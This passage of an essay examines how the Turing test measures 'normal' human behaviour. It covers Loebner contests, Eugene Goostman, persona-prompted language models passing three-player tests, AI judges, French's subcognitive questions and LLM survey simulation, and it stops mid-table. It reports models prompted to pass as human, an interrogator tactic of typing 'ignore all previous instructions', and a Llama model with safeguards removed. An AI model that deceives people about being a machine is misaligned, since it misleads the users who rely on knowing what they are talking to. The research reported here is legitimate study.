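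Very different populations can produce the same steady total. If one person in 10,000 commits forgery each year, everyone may have a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so, or a few people may do it every year and the rest never. Quetelet could forecast next year's total equally well in both cases, but knowing who the forgers were last year would help him predict who they will be next year only in the second case.

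In *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), the Dutch psychologist Peter Molenaar gave a general condition for applying group findings to individuals. The process being studied must be ergodic, a concept he borrowed from mathematics and physics. Here, that means observing one person for a long time gives the same statistics as observing many people at one moment. Everyone must therefore follow the same statistical model, and the model's properties, such as its mean and variance, must not change over time. Lasting differences between people violate the first requirement, and learning or ageing violates the second.

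A relationship between two variables can even reverse between a group and an individual. Ellen Hamaker, a methodologist, uses typing as an example. Across a group of people, those who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because they have had more practice. But when one of them types faster than usual, that person will probably make more mistakes. A model that learned only from comparisons between people would wrongly predict that hurrying reduces mistakes.

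Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus tested how well group data describe individuals in *Lack of Group-to-Individual Generalizability Is a Threat to Human Subjects Research* (2018). Using six studies that had measured the same people many times, they compared the variation between people with the variation within each person. The averages agreed to some extent, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than across the group. Group data may therefore give a fair idea of a person's usual level but greatly understate how much that person varies.

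A group average can still describe the group accurately if the sample represents it. Not every individual needs a separate model, either. When people follow the same process, pooling their data is best because it provides far more data than any one person could.

### Two groups with the same total

Two invented groups of 100 people show when a model of each person is worth having. Everyone repeatedly chooses between A and B. In the first group, 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B. In the second, each person chooses at random every time, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing A.

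With the names removed and the choices pooled, both groups show about 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B, so a population-level model fitted to the pooled choices will be the same for both. If the model always predicts A, the most common choice, it will be right 60 per cent of the time. It could instead sample, predicting A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time. The prediction and the choice are then both A in 36 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both B in 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), so sampling is right 52 per cent of the time.

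An individual-level model does much better in group one, where it can predict all of a person's later choices after seeing one. It has no advantage in group two, because everyone has the same chance of choosing A and each choice is independent of the last. A model that predicts each person will repeat their last choice scores 100 per cent in group one but 52 per cent in group two, which is worse than always guessing A.

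Sampling looks better if the aim is to imitate people rather than to predict them. In group two, the sampling model behaves exactly like every member, while a machine that always chose A would soon stand out. In group one, an interrogator who offered the sampling model the choice twice would see it switch 48 per cent of the time, which no real member ever does. To pass as a member of group one, a machine should choose A or B once, with 60:40 odds, and then stick to its choice. This machine would not model any particular member, but its designer would have to know that the members are consistent, which the pooled choices do not show.

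Asking everyone twice shows the difference between the groups. In group one, all 100 people give the same answer both times, while in group two about 52 do. A group's test-retest consistency is how often its members give the same answer when asked again later.

### How much a model of one person can gain

Most real groups are somewhere between these two. Counting correct guesses is a crude way to compare them, and log loss is a finer measure. The model assigns a probability to each possible action, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action the person took. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and 2 bits if it was one quarter.

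In both groups, a population-level model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.74 bits when the person chooses A and 1.32 bits when the person chooses B, for an average of 0.97 bits. No other fixed probability does better. A probability of 0.7, for example, would average 1.00 bits. In group one, an individual-level model that includes each person's habit has no penalty, an improvement of 0.97 bits over the population-level model. In group two, its best average is still 0.97 bits.

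The general rule uses entropy, written H, which is the lowest average log loss that any model can reach with the information it has. The best population-level model knows the situation but not the person. The best individual-level model knows both. The difference between their losses is

I(person; action | situation) = H(action | situation) − H(action | situation, person).

This quantity is the mutual information between person and action, given the situation. It measures how much knowing who is acting reduces uncertainty about what they will do. It is never negative, and it is the most that an individual-level model can gain over the best population-level model. If a model of one person appears to gain more, either the excess is due to chance in a small test or the population-level model used for comparison was not the best possible.

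The table applies the rule to the two groups and to two intermediate ones. All four have the same pooled choices, so always guessing A scores 60 per cent in each.

| Group | Correct guesses with the best individual-level model | Largest possible gain in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people always choose A, 40 always choose B | 100% | 0.97 bits |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 0 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 30% | 80% | 0.30 bits |
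| Half choose A 70% of the time, half 50% | 60% | 0.03 bits |

People in the bottom row do differ, but counting correct guesses doesn't show it. A is the best guess for someone who chooses A 70 per cent of the time, and it is as good a guess as B for someone who chooses A half the time, so the individual-level model guesses A for everyone. Log loss shows the difference because it also depends on how confident the model was.

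The words "given the situation" also matter, because taking the situation into account can reduce or increase what an individual-level model adds to a population-level one. Suppose that everyone carries an umbrella when it rains and nobody does otherwise. Records of who carried an umbrella and when would vary a lot, but a population-level model that knows the weather predicts them perfectly, so an individual-level model can't improve on it. Now suppose that half of a group drink coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone drinks coffee half the time, so a person's overall average doesn't distinguish them from anyone else. But once the time of day is known, learning who the person is provides one full bit of information, enough to determine which drink they have.

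The rule gives an upper limit, and a real model will usually fall short of it because it must learn each person's habits from a limited number of choices. Researchers who built models of particular chess players have measured how much such models gain in practice. In group one, a single choice is enough to learn everything about a person. In the bottom row of the table, sorting people into the two types with about 95 per cent accuracy would take roughly 60 choices from each person, and the gain would be at most 0.03 bits per choice.

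## What judges take to be a normal human: contests and experiments since 1991

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the imitation game, began at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Judges exchanged typed messages with hidden programs and hidden people and tried to tell them apart. In the first contest, they messaged one program or person at a time and had to keep to a single topic with each. *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* (Biever, 2023) reports that the contests stopped after 2019 because Hugh Loebner, the businessman who paid for them, had died and the money had run out.

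In the 1991 contest, one human witness knew so much about Shakespeare that judges repeatedly took her for a computer. A program in the same contest did well by making calculated typing errors. Both episodes, which Kabbach retells, fit the premise that interrogators call a player human when the player seems normal to them. The judges apparently thought that a normal person mistypes now and then and can't discuss Shakespeare at length.

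The judges' reasoning about Shakespeare made some sense. Suppose that one person in 1,000 could answer their questions, and one program in 20. If people and programs were equally common, a player who answered them would be 50 times more likely to be a program. But one in 1,000 is too low for the people in the contest. Each player had a single topic, so the organisers probably picked a witness who knew hers well, and experts were far more common among the witnesses than among the public.

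In 1993 a commentator named Fostel took the point further by imagining an alien robot that had absorbed all of Earth's libraries, media and daily conversations. Fostel thought it would fail the test because it would surpass every human intellectually, and no available human would be anything like it. He concluded that the game tests for humanity more than for intelligence. *The Economist* reported on the contest under the title "Artificial Stupidity" and asked who needs a machine that can't type.

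### People taken for machines

Judges often mistake a human witness for a machine. Researchers call this the confederate effect, because contest organisers called their hidden humans confederates. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators mistook about one in three human witnesses for machines, and they based their decisions mainly on witnesses' linguistic style and on social and emotional traits.

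Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised public games in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and describe the last of these in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities* (2016). At the earlier events, perfect spelling often revealed which players were programs, and Warwick and Shah concluded that an occasional spelling mistake makes a player more credible as a human. They have also advised human witnesses not to seem too knowledgeable. If a witness follows this advice, the interrogator is comparing the machine with a person who is also pretending, in this case to be more ordinary than they are.

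In 1995, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford used the confederate effect to object to the game. They argued that the game can't be detecting humanity, because many humans would fail it. The judge must call one of the two players a machine, so "half the human population would fail the species test".

The arithmetic is right if both players are human. Each game has one winner and one loser, so people win half their games on average. But that doesn't mean half of all people fail, because the average would be the same whether everyone won half the time or half of them always won and the other half always lost. In an ordinary game, the witness plays against a machine, and most people easily beat a weak one. Witnesses would lose half their games only if the machine were as convincing as they were.

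Kabbach replies that the paradox disappears if the game is a test of normality. A witness who loses has seemed less normal to that interrogator, which is no reason to doubt that the witness is human. To show how narrow an interrogator's idea of normal can be, Kabbach cites an online discussion about what to ask a player in the game. One user suggested mentioning "that September 11th thing", on the grounds that a human would understand it. Another replied that about 70 per cent of people on Earth probably would not.

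This explains why people fail, but it leaves intact Hayes and Ford's main point that the game doesn't detect humanity as such. As Kabbach says, pooling many verdicts evens out the judges' individual quirks, but it doesn't remove an expectation they all share. If every judge in 1991 had believed that no human knows that much about Shakespeare, adding more judges would only have produced more wrong verdicts about the same woman.

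### Eugene Goostman

The most famous result before language models came from the 2014 event, which Warwick and Shah held at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges tested five programs against a changing group of human witnesses. Each judge played five games of five minutes, questioning one program and one person side by side in each, for a total of 150 games, or 30 per program. The organisers asked the witnesses to be themselves but not to reveal who they were.

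The program Eugene Goostman fooled ten of 30 judges (33 per cent). It played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English, his second language. Vladimir Veselov, one of its makers, said in the University of Reading's announcement that a boy of that age can claim to know anything but isn't expected to know everything. Odd grammar and evasive answers also fit the character, so a judge could notice every weakness in the program and still think it human. Judging by his remarks in 1952, Turing would have allowed this kind of trick.

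The organisers had made the character more believable by telling the judges beforehand, as Warwick and Shah report, that the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers of English. Judges who decided that a player was human also had to say, if they could, whether it was a child, a teenager or an adult, and whether English was its first language. These questions gave the judges a broader idea of who might be playing than if they had expected an educated adult. This was fair, since such people exist and might have been playing. But the 33 per cent therefore measures how well the program met the standard for a boy like Eugene, which is lower than the standard for most people.

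The program also passed only narrowly, since it had to score more than 30 per cent and nine missed identifications instead of ten would have given it exactly 30. Judges could answer "unsure", and Warwick and Shah count a judge who couldn't say which player was the machine as having failed to identify it. Ten missed identifications therefore don't necessarily mean that ten people believed in the boy. If we ignore the "unsure" option, judges who guessed would make ten or fewer mistakes in 30 games about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is borderline even under the indistinguishability rule, and with so few games it is only weak evidence in the program's favour.

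The panel was not quite the non-expert jury that Turing had asked for either, since it included a professor of AI.

### Language models in the three-player game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which gives a better idea of what interrogators look for. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with a mean age of 21, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with a mean age of 39. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness.

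The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other. The interrogator wrote first in both conversations, and players took turns sending messages of up to 300 characters. The AI systems waited before replying, with longer delays for longer messages, so that their speed would not reveal which player was the AI. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which player was human, say how confident they were, and give a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

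The AI players were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Jones and Bergen gave all the language models a short instruction that they were about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave the models background that the human players would have, such as recent news and either the current psychology courses or the pay for the study. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt with instructions to be a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt because it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

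Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. For Llama, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent.

| AI player | Picked as human by students | Picked as human by Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
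| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Five minutes might be too short for interrogators to find a machine's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games that always lasted 15 minutes. Another 205 people recruited from Prolific played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5 scored only marginally above chance, but that is enough to pass under the indistinguishability rule.

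Prolific participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5 59 per cent of the time. That drop is too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at passing for human, because the game was also ten minutes longer. Llama, the same model with the same kind of prompt, also dropped, from 65 to 56 per cent. That smaller drop could be chance, or the extra time may have helped interrogators somewhat.

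### Who passes under which rule

Under the indistinguishability rule, both models with the persona pass in both populations, because neither scored significantly below half. Without the persona, they pass with the Prolific participants but fail with the students. ELIZA and GPT-4o fail. The results are the same for every row of the table if Turing's forecast is read as a 30 per cent pass mark.

This agreement is partly luck. If we pool the two populations, the models without a persona score above 30 per cent but significantly below 50, so they pass under one rule and fail under the other. GPT-4.5 without a persona did not fail with the Prolific participants because it played only 76 games against them. The same 42 per cent in 150 games would have been significantly below half.

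ELIZA came surprisingly close to the 30 per cent mark for a program from the 1960s. It won 20 of its 73 games with the Prolific participants, and two more wins would have taken it past 30 per cent. Eugene Goostman's 33 per cent looks less impressive by comparison, although the two experiments had different judges and witnesses.

Jones and Bergen didn't run games in which men pretended to be women, so the man-woman benchmark can't be applied to their results. If men had fooled interrogators about half the time, as they did in games run by Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, GPT-4.5 with the persona would have passed this benchmark too.

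### How the interrogators decided

Turing's sample questions were about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that the interrogators in this experiment made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. The interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style, followed by how smoothly the conversation went, and some could say only that a player felt right.

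Some popular strategies worked poorly. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective, probably because the models had learned from a great deal of writing about subjects such as love and the weather. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the player to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen note that these tactics may not have caused the better results, since the people who used them may already have been better interrogators.

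A player's ignorance of something was one of the most accurate reasons for calling that player human. The Shakespeare expert lost in 1991 because judges reasoned the same way, so this reasoning can work well on average and still fail with an unusual person.

Interrogators also had expectations about machines. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA was behaving unlike the helpful, polite chatbots people were used to, but it wasn't behaving like a normal person either. This is a problem for Kabbach's premise that interrogators choose the player who seems more normal. A sensible interrogator compares how likely a reply would be from a person with how likely it would be from a machine. If one person in 20 would be rude in such a game but only one machine in 200, rudeness is good evidence of a person, even though most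 people are polite.

The same comparison helps explain why typing errors made machines seem more human in 1991 and still do, and why they might stop doing so. If people came to expect machines to make such errors, the errors would no longer suggest a human. Jones and Bergen expect the game's results to change in this way as people's beliefs about machines and about one another change.

### What 73 per cent means

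GPT-4.5 with the persona easily passes under the indistinguishability rule. But if the aim is that nobody can tell the two players apart, the target is 50 per cent, and 73 per cent is as far from it as 27 per cent. Someone who knew the interrogators' record could identify the machine 73 per cent of the time by reversing every verdict. The mutual information between a verdict and the machine's identity is about 0.16 bits, the same as if the interrogators had been right 73 per cent of the time. It would be zero for an indistinguishable machine.

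A machine can score above 50 per cent without being more human than people in any deep sense. Suppose that half of all people use slang in a five-minute chat, and that interrogators treat slang as the sign of a human and guess when both players or neither use it. A machine that always uses slang will win every game against the people who don't and half its games against those who do, which comes to 75 per cent overall. A machine that used slang in half its games, as people do, would win 50 per cent.

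The first machine exaggerates a habit that interrogators associate with people, while the second matches how common the habit is among people. The second models the population better, but the first scores higher. An experimenter who wanted an accurate imitation would therefore have to treat a score well above half as an error and correct the machine, while a contestant who wanted to win would leave the machine unchanged.

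Jones and Bergen give a similar explanation. They say the game measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how poorly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI, so a machine can beat real people by doing better on either count. But they don't accept that a score above half is a failure. If two people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the time because of personality or manner of expression. On this view, a successful machine is like a person who seems more human than most people do.

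Whether that comparison holds depends on how much people vary. GPT-4.5 with the persona is within the human range, though at one end of it, only if some human witnesses would beat other people 73 per cent of the time. The hidden players in every game were one person and one AI system, so the win rates don't show how people do against one another. To find out more, Jones and Bergen suggest giving the human witnesses the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The witnesses might then do as well as the model.

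Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks can't explain the success, because in each game the machine had to seem more human than a real person did. But as the slang example shows, one trick is enough to beat real people if interrogators give it enough weight and many people don't use it. Adding the persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the underlying model, so manner evidently mattered a great deal. Besides changing the model's vocabulary, the persona may have led it to give shorter answers, admit ignorance or seem less eager to help.

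### Kabbach's forecast

Kabbach argued in August 2025 that models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass the Turing test because they model exceptional behaviour, while the game calls for normal behaviour. Developers train them to be correct because most customers want correct answers and perfect spelling. Kabbach cites a study by Restrepo Echavarría that found GPT-4 "too smart" to pass.

Jones and Bergen had released the first version of the 73 per cent result five months earlier, in March. This doesn't refute Kabbach outright, because the forecast was qualified. Kabbach was writing about models as companies usually supply them and did not claim that nobody could make one pass. Kabbach expected the models to seem normal enough where normal and correct behaviour are the same. Kabbach also allowed that a model might pass for a while on its way from "too bad to be normal" to "too good to be normal",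 and predicted that passing would become less likely as models improved.

The results without the persona support the part of the claim about ordinary models. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 failed with the students, even though the prompts for both GPT models said they were in a Turing test and should seem human. It is less clear that they failed because they were too clever. Interrogators seldom tested knowledge, and a chatbot's polite, tidy style can give it away even in small talk.

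Kabbach overestimated how hard the remedy would be. In Kabbach's account, a model would have to learn from normal human mistakes, and identifying them and rebuilding the training data would be a serious scientific challenge. Jones and Bergen instead used a prompt that told the model to imitate a young person who uses slang. This was enough, presumably because the training data already included plenty of informal writing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. He also says they won by making mistakes as a human would, which is the best-supported part of Kabbach's account.

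The prediction that success will be temporary remains open. Without a persona, the newer GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o, whereas the prediction implies it should have done worse if both models were already too good. GPT-5, released the month Kabbach's paper appeared, still passed in games three times as long. Its score was lower, but the longer games make the comparison unreliable as evidence of a decline. A more capable model should also be better at following a prompt to appear less knowledgeable, so there is no obvious reason for ability alone to make a prompted model fail.

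The winning character, a shy 19-year-old who uses slang, was not an average person either. He resembled the students more than the Prolific participants, who were about twice his age, yet GPT-4.5 did slightly better with the Prolific participants. The students were harder for every AI player to fool, perhaps because they could ask about local slang and places to eat on campus. The age gap may therefore not have helped GPT-4.5, but it clearly did not prevent the model from winning. As with Eugene Goostman, interrogators accepted a recognisable kind of person without requiring one typical of the participants.

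### When machines do the judging

If the game measures what people expect of one another, a judge with different expectations should give different verdicts. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared human and AI judges in 72,191 tests in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks, then asked 1,916 people and 10 AI judges whether the answers came from humans.

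Three of the tasks involved language: writing a caption for an image, naming a word associated with another word, and holding a conversation. The others involved vision: naming the main colour in an image, listing three things in it, and moving one's eyes over it. In most of the tests, the judge saw a finished answer or conversation and could not ask questions to look for weaknesses, which made the tests much easier for machines than Turing's game.

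The main AI judges were simple programs that learned from labelled examples to tell human answers from machine answers. A 2025 version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives these results for four of the tasks. Random guessing would score 50 per cent in every column.

| Task | Human judges, correct on human answers | Human judges, correct on machine answers | AI judge, correct on human answers | AI judge, correct on machine answers |
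|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

The human judges mistook about a third of the human captions and conversations for machine work, a rate similar to that of interrogators in the 2023 experiment with GPT-4. They identified the machines' captions and conversations slightly less often than they would have by guessing. The AI judge did better on almost every task, even though it saw only one sentence at a time in the conversation task, while people saw whole conversations. It did much better on word associations, but people were better at judging colours.

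Much of this advantage came from practice. The AI judges had learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the people had been given none. In a separate experiment, people did receive feedback. When an AI judge learned from only as many examples as they had received, people did better on captions and colours, the two were about equal on conversation, and the AI judge kept its lead in the other tasks. AI judges did slightly worse than people on conversations from systems they had not learned from. A group of 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other human judges did, but they were no better at recognising human ones.

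The chatbot Blenderbot shows most clearly that a machine can seem human to people without closely resembling them. In conversations between two AI systems, human judges called Blenderbot human 67 per cent of the time, while they called the speakers in conversations between two people human only 64 per cent of the time. Yet the AI judge found Blenderbot the easiest of all the language models to detect. Its sentences evidently had regularities that set them apart from human ones, but people were not looking for these. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the sense of the whole conversation than to the statistics of single sentences.

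How well the systems imitated people was also largely unrelated to their accuracy. The image-captioning system GIT scored higher than a rival, BLIP, on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human. If people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake is wrong but imitates them well. This supports Kabbach's distinction between correct and normal behaviour, though the mistake a machine needs to copy may be specific to one picture.

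The tests closest to Turing's game gave very different results. In each test, a judge used a mobile app to question one person and one AI system for up to 20 exchanges. When the machine was GPT-3.5, judges were right every time. The model sometimes identified itself as an AI program when asked about a sensitive subject, and judges could also recognise it by the length and timing of its replies. They were still right every time when the researchers asked the human players to imitate a machine. When 28 judges played against a later model, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, they made some mistakes, though fewer in longer conversations.

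GPT-4o's results show how much the set-up can matter. Interrogators picked it as the human in only about a fifth of Jones and Bergen's games. When Zhang and colleagues used it to produce answers for their six tasks, judges' accuracy was between 44 and 56 per cent on every task. Different prompts may account for part of the gap, but a model can also write a plausible caption without being able to keep seeming human under questioning.

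In the colour task, an AI judge could do better than chance from the colour names, without seeing the images. People's answers included many names that hardly anyone gave. A judge who expects the normal answer could well count any one of these names against the person who gave it. A system that always named the most typical colour would avoid that suspicion, but its answers as a whole would lack the rare names.

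## Whose average: culture and the choice of population

The typical answer to a question depends on whom you ask. Suppose people in one country start dinner at six, on average, and people in another country of the same size start at ten. The average for both countries together is eight, when hardly anyone in either country starts dinner. A designer who wants a machine to imitate the average human therefore has to choose a population first. Kabbach notes, following Hacking, that Quetelet's average man represented a people or a nation, never the whole species.

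### French's rating questions

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) based an objection to the imitation game on culture. He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He compared the game to a test for flight on an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. The islanders accept that something can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and albatrosses fail, so the test is really for flying like a local seagull.

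French's argument depends on what he calls subcognitive questions. The answers reveal unconscious associations between ideas that a person has built up over a lifetime. People from the same culture have similar associations, so they tend to answer these questions similarly. An interrogator can therefore put 50 to 100 of them to a sample of people before the game and average the answers. During the game she asks both players the same questions and judges the player whose answers are closer to the averages to be the human. A machine that has never fallen off a bicycle or tasted a strawberry will have different associations. French thought that nobody could program the right ones in by hand, because there are too many and an interrogator can always invent new questions.

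One of French's questions asks how plausible "Flugblogs" would be, from 0 to 10, as the name of a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal. He thinks the name would be awful because it brings to mind words such as "ugly", "thug" and "blob". He thinks "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear, because it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". Other questions, such as "Rate pens as weapons" and "Rate dry leaves as hiding places", use ordinary words. French would give the leaves about 4, although no dictionary definition of dry leaves mentions hiding.

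Suppose the people in the sample rate Flugblogs 2 on average as a name for a cereal, and Flugly 8 as a name for a teddy bear. If one player answers 3 and 7 and the other answers 6 and 5, the first is 1 point away from the average on each question, while the second is 4 points away on the cereal and 3 on the teddy bear. The interrogator picks the first player as the human, and with 50 questions she could be much more confident.

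This method favours players whose ratings are close to average, a weakness French doesn't discuss. People from the same culture disagree, and a typical person's ratings might be 2 points away from the averages. A machine whose ratings were only 1 point away would usually be closer than the witness, so the interrogator would pick the machine as the human. A machine that repeated the poll results would beat almost everyone. To catch it, the interrogator would also have to check whether each player's ratings differ from the averages as much as people's do, just as an interrogator would need to check how much the answers for pi vary in Turing's example.

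French also spelled out what he thought was Turing's unstated assumption, that the interrogator, the witness and the people in the sample all come from one culture, and that the machine pretends to belong to it. A player who said "I don't speak English" would therefore give itself away as the machine. Eugene Goostman, the program that posed as a Ukrainian boy, would have violated this assumption. But a real Ukrainian boy's ratings might also be far from the average for English-speaking adults, and French's interrogator would then take him for a machine.

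### Whether text can supply the associations

The computer scientist Peter Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a machine without a body could find the associations in text. His program used a search engine to count how often words appeared near each other on about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name, it looked for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", then converted the frequencies to a scale from 1 to 10. Flugly scored 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a film and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order French had predicted. The program also rated coconut shells above radios, and radios above banana peels, as musical instruments.

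These results are weaker than they look. Turney's conversion always gave the lowest frequency a 1 and the highest a 10, however close they were. The actress score came from a single web page about a milk processors' advertising campaign, which contained the word "Fluid". The teddy bear probably did well because the search also matched "Fluffy". Turney checked the ratings only with an informal survey, and admitted that a large one would have been more persuasive.

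French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on new questions. They asked 26 American students to rate lawyers as various things, and the students rated slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks highest. The program rated slimeballs lowest and computers, cats and telephones highest. It also chose "John" from 20 names as the best for both a father and a mother, because "father" and "mother" tend to appear in the same texts.

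They added that even a much better program would lose, because an interrogator could try her questions on it beforehand and keep only those it got wrong. Such an interrogator is much stronger than Turing's average one. The method could even make a human being look like a machine, if the interrogator knew a particular person's answers in advance and chose the questions on which they differed most from the average.

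The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the broader charge that the game is biased towards creatures like us by arguing that Turing never made success in the game necessary for intelligence. But French had already accepted this. He objected that we can learn little about intelligence in general from a test that only a human-like being can pass.

French (2012) later conceded, in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, that blogs, social media and recordings of people's daily lives might let a computer answer many questions about feelings and reactions. He still thought that questions about the body would expose it. For example, if you put your palms together with your middle fingers folded down so that their knuckles touch, you can't separate your ring fingers. Someone might describe this online, he wrote, but there are thousands of similar facts. He expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable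 future and recommended giving up the test.

Jones and Bergen later found that language models passed in games of five and 15 minutes. Those games were easier than the one French described, because the interrogators had not polled anyone beforehand. The closest evidence on associations comes from Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, in which trained AI judges noticed differences between machines' and people's answers that human judges missed. That result doesn't show how closely a recent model would match a population's average ratings. A fair test would need new questions, because French's articles are probably in the models' training text.

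### A game for members of one culture

French's assumption about culture matters even if nobody asks a rating question. In *Making the right identification in the Turing test* (2000), which Kabbach quotes, Traiger writes that the game is unlikely to work "if the players come from very different cultures". Kabbach gives an extreme case in which the interrogators know no English and both players write only in English. The interrogators can only guess, so the machine passes whatever it writes.

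Milder mismatches are harder to notice. Two people can share a language and still have different ideas of what is normal in religion, sport or food. Kabbach argues that an experimenter can't guarantee that the players' expectations agree on every subject that might come up. Kabbach also warns that psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. If experimenters recruit for the imitation game in the same way, the "normal human" in their results will be normal for a small part of the world.

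Sociologists have used the game for two decades to study this kind of difference, by testing whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. In one study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to have difficulty too, because Finnish makes up a small part of models' training text and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language.

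The researchers ran the game in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. Each of the 36 participants questioned one person and the model, with no time limit, and also acted as a witness for someone else. The researchers gave the model the participants' instructions and had it write its own persona prompt, to keep their own ideas of a typical Finn out of the experiment. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed, although with so few verdicts the judges' true success rate could be from about a third to two thirds.

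Judges who went by a player's language were wrong more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Judges did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Sharing a culture with the player was therefore not enough to help them, because the model could copy the part of it they relied on most.

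The Finnish result counts against French's claim that a machine must have lived as its judges have. But an earlier game among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, gives his claim some support. The model's answers got the facts and slang of climbing right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. People write a great deal about ordinary life, so a model may need less experience of its own to imitate a typical member of a nation than a member of a small group with unusual physical experiences.

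### Language models as survey respondents

Survey researchers have to say which population they are studying, so their data give a more direct way to find out whose average a model reproduces. *Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, found that language models' results on psychological tasks were most like those of people in WEIRD societies, and that the similarity fell as cultural distance from those societies increased.

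Researchers have also tried to make models answer as particular groups would. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) summarises the early attempts. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a model the backgrounds of real survey participants and had it answer in their place. That year, Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions models expressed differed substantially from those of American demographic groups, and that describing a group in the prompt reduced the difference only modestly. People aged 65 or over were among the groups whose views the models' default answers matched worst.

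To compare a model with a group, researchers need to know what share of the group chose each answer, and the same for the model. They can get the model's shares by giving it descriptions of many people and having it answer once for each, or by asking it to estimate the percentages directly. In this invented example, 100 people from one town rate their trust in the police from 1 to 5, and a model simulates 100 people from the same town.

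| Trust in the police | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 80 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 (complete) | 20 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The means agree exactly, but a council that used the simulation to find out how many residents have no trust in the police would get 0 instead of 20. Two common measures show the difference. Total variation distance is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real ones, here 50 per cent. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer would have to move along the scale. The moves here average 0.9 steps per person, and dividing by the longest possible move, four steps, gives about 0.23.

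Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used these measures on four models. They compared the models' answers with those of people in 13 countries on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. The model simply answered in English in one version, played a person from the country in another, and predicted how such a person would answer in a third. The table shows the average distance from the country's real answers.

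| Model | English, no country named | Playing a person from the country | Predicting that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
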